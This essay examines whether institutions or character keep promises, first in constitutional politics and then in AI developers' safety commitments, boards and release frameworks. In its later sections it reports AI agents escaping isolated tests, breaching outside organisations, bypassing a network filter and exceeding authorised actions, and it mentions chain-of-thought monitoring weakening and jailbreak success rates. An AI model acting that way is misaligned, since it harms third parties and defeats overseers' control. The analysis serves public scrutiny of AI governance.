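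The comparison with a game supports the self-enforcement reply, since even a selfish player wants to play again tomorrow. Each party holds back because it expects to be in the minority one day. But Tushnet argues that hardball occurs when politicians see a chance to transform the constitutional order permanently. A party that expects to win permanently no longer has that reason to hold back, so self-interest stops supporting restraint at about the point where restraint would matter most.

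Restraint is also a greater disadvantage when the other side doesn't show it. In *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, Joseph Fishkin and David Pozen argue that both American parties play hardball, but that Republican officeholders have been more likely to do so since at least the mid-1990s. If they are right, Democrats who held back in those years may have rewarded the conduct they disliked.

Virtue is needed here mainly in party leaders and the members whose votes they need. If a party holds 54 of a chamber's 100 seats, five of its members can stop a manoeuvre by voting with the other side. Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan to add up to six justices to the Supreme Court failed in a Senate that his own party dominated. Levitsky and Ziblatt count its defeat as a victory for forbearance. Some of the Democrats who opposed him may have wanted to protect the constitution, but others distrusted his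 economic programme or feared what a more compliant court would do in their states.

A designer can instead remove the temptation. When Republicans in Colorado, Georgia and Texas redrew electoral districts in the middle of a decade, they broke a norm of doing so only at the start. Pozen (2019) recommends giving the job to a politically neutral body instead of legislators, as most of the world does. This is probably the best reply to the argument from hardball, because the legislators' greed no longer matters. But each reform addresses only one abuse, and somebody has to spot the abuse, pass the reform and keep the new body neutral.

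More forbearance isn't always better. Levitsky and Ziblatt concede that the courteous relations between American parties after the 1870s rested partly on an agreement to leave white rule in the South alone. The parties did restrain themselves, but their restraint harmed black citizens.

### What a free state cannot command

Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a German constitutional lawyer who later became a judge on the Federal Constitutional Court, made the broadest version of the case in the 1960s. He wrote that the liberal, secular state depends on preconditions it cannot guarantee. He argued that a state which leaves people free can survive only if they regulate their own freedom, through moral conviction and some common outlook. If the state used law and force to produce those convictions, it would cease to be liberal and would again resemble the states that imposed a single faith on their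 subjects, a model Europe had abandoned after its wars of religion.

A country with one police officer for every 300 people depends on most people behaving well when no one is watching. But much of that good behavior is in their own interest. A shopkeeper who wants regular customers gives honest change, and Kant's devils would presumably do the same. A state can also support the conditions that Böckenförde says it can't guarantee, just as it supports farming by building canals. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas has replied to Böckenförde that democratic life can produce the solidarity a constitution needs, as citizens argue over what their rights mean.

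Böckenförde was rather vague about which convictions people need. Two American political theorists have been more specific. William Galston, in *Liberal Purposes* (1991), asks every citizen for law-abidingness, loyalty to the country's basic principles, tolerance and enough independence to look after themselves. Voters should also be able to judge candidates' character and should not demand more public services than they are willing to pay for. He thinks leaders also need the patience to work within constitutional limits and the strength to refuse popular demands that would do harm.

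In *Liberal Virtues* (1990), Stephen Macedo associates judges with impartiality, legislators with sympathy for views unlike their own, and executives with the resolve to act on their decisions. He wants ordinary citizens to have all of these traits, because he thinks that people who share power should be able to justify its use to one another.

Galston and Macedo argue that a liberal state can encourage these virtues even though it is supposed to be neutral between ways of life, because it was never neutral about everything. It can favour a trait because shared institutions need it, without claiming that the trait belongs to the best human life. A monk and a banker disagree about how to live, for example, but both are safer among tolerant neighbours. The state can teach such traits in school and encourage them indirectly by giving people practice, as jury service does.

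The policy still burdens some ways of life more than others. In the 1980s, Protestant parents in Tennessee objected that school readers exposed their children to beliefs contrary to the parents' own, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1987. Macedo defended the school, arguing that future citizens have to learn about people unlike themselves. Galston would generally accommodate religious families more. He thinks that tolerance is compatible with complete certainty about one's own faith, and that a free society includes the right to live an unexamined life.

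Galston believes that if virtue becomes weak enough, no institutional design can cope. He doesn't say how weak that is, which makes the claim hard to test, and many of the traits on his list benefit the people who have them anyway. But willingness to pay for the services one demands is a harder case for the self-enforcement reply. Voters can take the benefits now and leave the debt to people who are too young to vote. Those people can't remove the government or refuse to lend to it, so until they grow up they depend on a majority of older voters to show restraint.

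## Have AI developers kept promises that nobody could enforce?

Frontier developers have made many promises to governments and the public that nobody could enforce. Some were very easy to keep, so keeping them is weak evidence of good character. A few are more informative because keeping them could have meant losing a lot of money or falling behind competitors.

### The 2023 White House commitments

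In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the Biden White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple the following July. Among other things, they promised to test new models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. They said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no way to monitor compliance.

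In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

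Companies scored an average of 53.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3 per cent. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
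| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangers | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

(For model weights, Wang and colleagues give 17 per cent in their abstract. Palantir accounts for the difference, since they list it at zero in the text and give it full marks in the tables.)

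A company could get a low score without breaking any commitment, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security, for example, may prefer not to describe it. High scores can also mislead. Many companies got full marks for labelling audio and images because none of their models generated either. Meta got its point for child protection because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores are therefore a better measure of what companies disclosed than of what they did, and they can't show whether the commitments changed any company's behaviour.

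Still, the pattern roughly fits the knave assumption that companies act only in their own interest. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a list of capabilities also advertises the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, by giving its AI Safety Institute access to their models. They may have done so out of public spirit, or because it was an easy way to gain goodwill.

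### Directors with the power to say no

A company can try to make its promises more credible by giving power to people who don't profit from breaking them. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including its commercial business. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and the outside directors held no shares in the business.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and had offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

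On paper, these directors had both the legal power and the personal motive that Madison thought a check needs. But they couldn't run the company without its staff, who could all leave together. Many employees were probably loyal to Altman, and they also had money at stake because OpenAI was preparing a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion. The directors weakened their position further by giving almost no details of their reasons. In Weingast's model, people resist together when they can all see that someone has broken a known rule, and the directors had shown OpenAI's staff no such breach.

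A law firm reviewed the crisis for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, nevertheless wrote in *The Economist* the same year that they had come to believe self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

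Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, starting with one out of five and rising in stages to a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. The trustees picked the software executive Jay Kreps for the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

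The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board, so it can't veto individual releases. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, so its independence depends on enough investors tolerating it. Nobody knows how the trustees would behave in a crisis like OpenAI's, since they have never publicly opposed the company's leaders on anything important. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, would rather have the Trust than not, but sees little reason for much confidence in it given its members and Anthropic's past actions.

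### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer, in September 2023. Anthropic promised that if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, the company would put stricter safeguards in place before going further, and would pause if they weren't ready.

Anthropic kept the part of this promise that came due first. In May 2025 it turned on its third level of safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model's risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could easily have used the same uncertainty as a reason to wait. The safeguards included filters to block dangerous answers about weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes the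 work this took across many departments, including dealing with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. He is convinced that Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to misuse without something much like the policy.

The next levels would have been far more expensive, and Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, before reaching them. It kept its existing safeguards but dropped the pledge to pause. It also moved several of the strictest measures, including protecting its model weights from theft by states, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

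Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

1. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove that they were dangerous. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results came in.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
3. A single company might find the higher levels of protection impossible. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

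Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter about competition, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year and says slow regulation did not prompt it. He thinks the old policy had a design flaw. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop work for years, so the people assessing the model were under pressure to find that it had not. This is a serious objection to strict promises, because a promise that makes an honest finding ruinous for the company gives the people who produce the evidence a reason to slant it, and nobody outside the company would be likely to notice.

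Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. According to Zvi, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them could not have read the policy. Some people say they chose careers partly because of such assurances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger answered that he had only said what the conditions were, and had never said that Anthropic would not change them. Another commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make.

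Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version also had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival on the verge of causing a catastrophe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the second version widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Karnofsky admits that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

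Anthropic probably followed the wording of its policy, but it did not keep the promise that many of its employees had described. It did at least announce the change openly, and before the pledge would have forced it to stop. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still wants people to trust the company less as a result, which seems fair, because outsiders have no reason to rely on companies' future promises if companies can drop them without consequences.

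Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models. The board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models are already dangerous. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but warmed to it, because they prefer candour to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

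The Trust doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle to any of this. Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, and the board included directors whom the trustees had chosen. Those directors may sincerely have agreed with Karnofsky, but outsiders can't tell from their votes whether they would ever oppose management.

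North and Weingast found that concern for reputation restrains rulers least when they are fighting for survival. Anthropic's record fits this finding fairly well, since the company kept its promise when that required a moderate sacrifice and withdrew it when it expected the sacrifice to be enormous.

### Why did developers pause training in 2026?

Developers did pause some of their training a few months later, though no pledge of this kind required it. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be working inside an isolated test. In response, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

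On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work more broadly in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1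 Astra model.

Conscience may have played a part in all this, but so could several selfish motives, including fear of liability. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, and each further escape makes it harder to claim it was an accident. The training pauses came after agents had already broken in or got out, which is when this motive is strongest. It explains less about OpenAI's decision on 7 August to stop internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI had just said that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, so it was acting on what the model might do. But it made the decision only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when the company was under close public scrutiny.

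Publicity explains OpenAI's conduct over the summer well. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour, since some of the breaches it reported were months old. Even so, after the Hugging Face affair, a leak would have looked much worse for Anthropic than disclosing the breaches itself.

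Fear of regulation is harder to assess. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House called the main developers to a meeting about rules for frontier models in early August. By September, a senator and the Federal Trade Commission were both investigating. But Trump was publicly promising not to slow the industry down, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. That is odd behavior for a company pausing to avoid regulation, unless it thought it could shape the rules or bear their cost more easily than its rivals.

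Developers also have an engineering reason to stop. A developer whose agents escape from their tests can't rely on the test results or be sure its own systems are secure, and it would want to fix this even if nobody else were affected.

The summer pauses did not require much sacrifice either. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run. The September pause had no end date and was a bigger sacrifice, so it is the best evidence among these cases that developers acted from conscience, though the selfish motives had also grown stronger by then. All the pauses suggest that developers will stop for a while once something has visibly gone wrong. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would stop for a danger it had only predicted, which is what Anthropic's old pledge was about.

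The pauses lend some support to Karnofsky's argument that a company can respond sensibly without binding itself in advance. Zvi had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and the pause did the company real harm. A few weeks without some of its training environments probably doesn't meet that standard.

### The White House accord

Six developers made new promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with an order Trump gave in June, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Under the accord the companies examine themselves, which Trump called "self-policing".

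The accord's four layers are the company's own controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. The controls are supposed to catch things such as help with biological weapons or attempts to break into computer systems. The committee receives reports from the other three layers.

A company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under the accord, and it would be hard to define what counts as ignoring one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor or specified a testing method, and that the companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. A developer can therefore choose its auditor and help write the standard that the auditor applies. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories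 conceded that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

Their main step since then was a meeting with Trump's AI task force on 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing. Besides hiring the auditor, each company agreed to form its internal team by 31 December and to announce by then how it will introduce controls that keep its models out of systems where they don't belong. CNA adds that the companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. These are plans, so we can't yet learn much from them about whether the companies will keep their word.

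Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the particular company and open to public checking. The accord does better than the 2023 commitments on two of these points. It applies only to companies that make frontier models or the chips they run on, so signatories can keep fewer of its promises by doing nothing. The companies have also since agreed to deadlines, which let outsiders check whether each company has hired an auditor by the end of December and convened its board committee by the end of January. But the companies have not agreed to publish their auditors' findings, and a selfish developer could meet every deadline with a friendly auditor and a committee that rarely objects.

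Anthropic and OpenAI had separately pledged, earlier in September, to let embedded evaluators work inside their companies.

### Enlightened absolutism

Andrew Hall would not expect much from any of these arrangements. He wrote *The Enlightened Absolutists* in response to the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic sets out the values Claude should have and even tells Claude to resist illegitimate grabs for power by Anthropic itself. Hall admires the document but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time.

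Hall draws a comparison with Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and abolished torture. No institution could make Frederick's successors share his values. Hall thinks a company's culture is just as fragile, and that Anthropic could lose its values after a stock market listing, a takeover or a change of leader. About a month after he wrote this, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, although none of those events had happened.

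As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven people whose only job would be to prevent a dictatorship by Anthropic, a government or the AI itself. A contract would guarantee them access to safety tests, release decisions and internal deliberations. A vote of the board or a petition from employees could delay any release by 90 days while independent experts reviewed it. If Anthropic refused to grant that much, the board could at least warn the public.

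The employee petition is probably the most useful part, because staff may see a danger long before any outsider does. The delay is also mild enough that a board might use it. OpenAI's directors had only a drastic option, and using it nearly destroyed the company. But Hall doesn't explain who would appoint or pay the members, so his board could end up as friendly to the company as an auditor the company hired. A power to delay releases also wouldn't stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

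The usual reply is that a company that restrains itself will lose to rivals that don't. Karnofsky and Kaplan both argue along these lines, and Karnofsky adds that a lone pause would probably look like a false alarm while the evidence of danger remains unclear. Hall has three answers. A company with credible limits may attract better researchers and more trust, much as England could borrow more cheaply after 1688. The first company to accept an outside board would also embarrass the others into following. If neither works, a company could promise to accept an outside board once its main rivals do.

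The first two answers are rather optimistic. Anthropic got other companies to publish safety frameworks after it published its own. But publishing a framework costs far less than a 90-day delay, and in February Anthropic concluded that it could not meet the most expensive requirements alone.

Suppose two developers, A and B, would each gain 6 if both accepted outside boards and 3 if neither did. If only one accepts, it gains 1 and its rival gains 8. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 3. Now suppose A makes a binding conditional promise to accept a board if and only if B does. B can no longer gain 8 by refusing, because A would refuse too. B must now choose between 6 and 3, so it accepts even if it is selfish.

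Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, and he could be right if some developers don't believe in the danger. If B thinks the risks are imaginary, it may value joint restraint at only 2, so A's offer won't appeal to it. B could also accept a board but hide its most powerful model from the board, hoping to still get the payoff of 8. A can safely make its promise only if it has some way to detect a hidden model.

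## Can a written rule decide whether a model is released?

A promise to hold back dangerous models means little until someone decides which models are dangerous. Developers try to settle this in advance by including definitions and tests in their safety frameworks. But someone still has to apply those definitions to a model that didn't exist when the company wrote them, and often has to do so only weeks before the company hopes to sell it.

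### Rules and standards

A government that wants safe roads can set a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, which is a rule, or require drivers to go at a reasonable speed, which is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, but a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges whether a driver's speed was reasonable for the road and the weather.

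A rule costs more to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance, but it costs less to use. Under a standard, everyone it covers has to guess what a court would decide, and every court has to work out the answer again. Rules are therefore cheaper overall when the same situation comes up often. Suppose a precise release rule costs $10 million in research and saves $1 million each time a developer uses it. It pays for itself after ten releases, but if new models make it obsolete after four, a standard would have been cheaper.

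Developers have moved towards standards, roughly as this reasoning predicts. Anthropic explains in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which protections will then be enough. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid, so it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

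OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Before then, according to Fortune (2025), it had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". It also used to add safeguards to a model and run the capability tests again. OpenAI now calls that method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, compares rules and standards mainly by the cost of information. This leaves out the decision-maker's conflict of interest, which matters a great deal here. A developer applies its own standard before anything has happened and makes money if it decides to release the model, whereas a court judges a driver after a crash and gains nothing from either verdict.

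### From a threshold to a signature

A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would make severe harm much more likely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

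In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

| Step | What OpenAI fixed in advance | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Define the threshold | The wording of High and Critical | What counts as "many" or "hardened" |
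| Test the model | Automated tests, with a warning score | Whether the framework covers this model, and whether it needs deeper tests |
| Allow for weak testing | Every result is a lower bound | How much more the model can really do |
| Decide if it crossed | An advisory group reviews the results | The conclusion, from all the evidence |
| Assess the safeguards | A written report on each route to harm | Whether the remaining risk is small enough |
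| Sign | The chief executive or a delegate decides | Whether to accept that risk |

Only the automated tests are close to mechanical, and a score above or below the warning level does not settle the matter by itself.

OpenAI could make its allowance for weak testing more mechanical. Testers try to draw out everything a model can do, which they call elicitation, but attackers with more time or better tools may draw out more. Suppose the warning score is 60 out of 100 and the model gets 52. If testers always had to add 15 points, the model would exceed the warning score without anyone having to make a judgment. OpenAI sets no such margin. A fixed margin would be crude, but it would prevent anyone from shrinking the allowance to suit a launch date.

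The advisory group consists of OpenAI leaders. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely from 24 February 2026. For the first time, it had reviewed a model for 24 hours beforehand to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. The model then proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave selected partners access for defensive cybersecurity only.

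Anthropic's written policy did not require it to withhold the model from general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model, states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from" the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for new ones, for sabotage by an AI system and for automated research, but none for hacking. A selfish company could apparently have sold the model to everyone, with its usual safeguards, without breaking the policy. Anthropic gave up those sales, at least for a while, which is some evidence of good faith, though it also avoided blame for any attacks that customers might have carried out with the model.

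Anthropic describes the decision only as something "we decided". The policy gives a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, final authority to decide how a new model changes the company's published assessment of catastrophic risk. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes amendments to it, and approves development and release decisions under it.

Two of the thresholds needed a lot of interpretation. One covers models that "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already do this, because they make such teams more productive in general. It interpreted the threshold as requiring a much bigger change, like constant access to a world-leading expert. In one trial, it asked biologists with doctorates to use Mythos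 Preview to plan a catastrophe, and every plan had critical flaws.

Anthropic's interpretation is sensible, because otherwise almost any useful model would cross the threshold. But a company that only wanted to avoid crossing it could have written the same explanation.

The threshold for automated research contains a number, but applying it still requires judgment. A model crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years of progress take one, and automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed this to causes other than automation and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Mythos Preview also scored close to the maximum on many of the company's most objective tests, so Anthropic relied more on trends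 and on reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective".

Even the policy's deadlines depend on judgement. Anthropic must publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that it poses significant new risks, but the policy sets no deadline for that determination.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. That day, it paused only the work that lacked stricter controls.

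OpenAI's framework says that once a model has reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. A finding of "cannot rule out" does not quite meet that condition. For a model that is only forecast to reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards during development but does not specify which ones.

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical 25 days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same announcement, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly held that Astra was Critical while the safeguards weren't ready, the only situation in which the rule would have required a halt. Perhaps OpenAI was more careful than the rule required, since it tightened its controls before it was sure Astra was Critical. But a company could also avoid a halt by delaying its finding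 until the safeguards were finished, and the public documents would look much the same.

The evidence that Astra was Critical was strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when a browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

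A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so a company looking for an excuse might have rated the model High. OpenAI chose the interpretation that brought it more work and delay. A purely selfish company would probably have preferred an earlier launch, although the label OpenAI chose is also good advertising.

Whether the safeguards were good enough is harder to assess, because the framework has no formula for deciding if a given refusal rate is sufficient. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. This figure doesn't account for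 OpenAI's other layers of protection, including filters and bans.

OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra's better behaviour made up for a weaker way of checking it. In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. However, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitoring partly relies on that reasoning.

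*Path to Astra* does not name that person. Under the framework, it would have been Sam Altman or someone he had chosen. The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking abilities.

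### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI then shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The release had been planned for October, but in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

That result did not automatically rule out a release. If a model is High or Critical, as a successor to Astra presumably would be, OpenAI needs a written case that the model won't cause severe harm on its own initiative. The company can base this case on one or more of five claims: that the model can't act alone for long, has good values, follows instructions, is reliably supervised, or lacks the access it would need to do harm. The tests seriously weakened the claim that the model follows instructions, but OpenAI could still have argued that supervision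 and restricted access were enough.

Under the framework, the decision again belonged to Altman or his delegate. Unless OpenAI publishes the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, outsiders can't tell whether he followed his advisers or was more cautious than they were. The decision is evidence of restraint, but OpenAI's agents had already escaped their limits several times that summer, so even a selfish chief executive might have hesitated to sell a model with the same fault.

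### Does judgement make character indispensable?

Nobody can foresee every model, so developers have to use vague words like "significantly" and "sufficiently" in their frameworks. A person who wants to release a model can usually find a defensible reading of those words that allows it. An honest person may reach the same reading and give the same reasons, so outsiders can't easily punish people who act in bad faith without also punishing honest ones. If this argument is right, a framework protects the public only if the person interpreting it wants it to.

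The argument is strongest when a model is close to the rule's threshold. Astra's attack through the browser, by contrast, would have been hard to explain away, and a chief executive who tried would have needed many engineers to keep quiet. The argument also doesn't show that the decision-maker needs virtue, since fear of disgrace can make someone interpret a rule honestly. And good character isn't enough, because honest people make mistakes. Anthropic admits that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

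Defenders of procedures can accept that judgement is unavoidable and still try to limit the damage that a dishonest judge can do.

One kind of rule keeps a model unreleased until someone shows that it is safe, so doubt or delay blocks release. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for internal use, under which staff could not use Astra until it had passed what OpenAI calls a blocking alignment evaluation. But a dishonest leader could declare that the model had passed, or call a wide release a "limited preview". If the rule covers only public release, he could also use the model inside the company for as long as he likes.

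A framework may also contain an exception. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit what it is doing, and remain more protective than the rival. Outsiders could easily check only the public admission.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview resembles one. It starts from the specific danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, then considers how the model behaves and what it can do. Critics can challenge each step of such an argument, which they can't do with a bare statement that the model is safe. But a dishonest author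 can argue soundly about one narrow danger and leave out others. For example, a sound case about customers misusing a model might never mention the risk of someone stealing it. Reviewers need enough knowledge and access to notice what is missing, and outside checks on the test results are a separate problem.

Publishing its reasons makes it harder for a company to change its standard quietly. Anthropic has stated publicly that constant access to a world-leading expert would cross its threshold for new weapons. If a later model plainly offers that, the company will have trouble explaining why it doesn't count. A dishonest leader could still invent respectable reasons for a decision he made for money, or amend the policy before a model arrives that would cross the threshold. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4 in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its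 safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, while still assessing Astra. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this quickly, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest leader to pass off a self-serving change as routine.

Requiring a second person to approve a release helps if the two people are independent. If three executives in ten would approve a release they knew to be dangerous, the chance that two chosen at random would both approve it is about 9 per cent. If the first executive picks the second for loyalty, the chance rises back towards 30 per cent. OpenAI's advisory group has this weakness because the chief executive appoints it, and it also has no veto.

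At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the regular risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust vote only when the case relies heavily on rivals' models, so a dishonest chief executive could avoid the vote by giving a different reason. Since April, Anthropic has also let the Trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This makes it harder to choose a friendly reviewer, if the trustees use the power.

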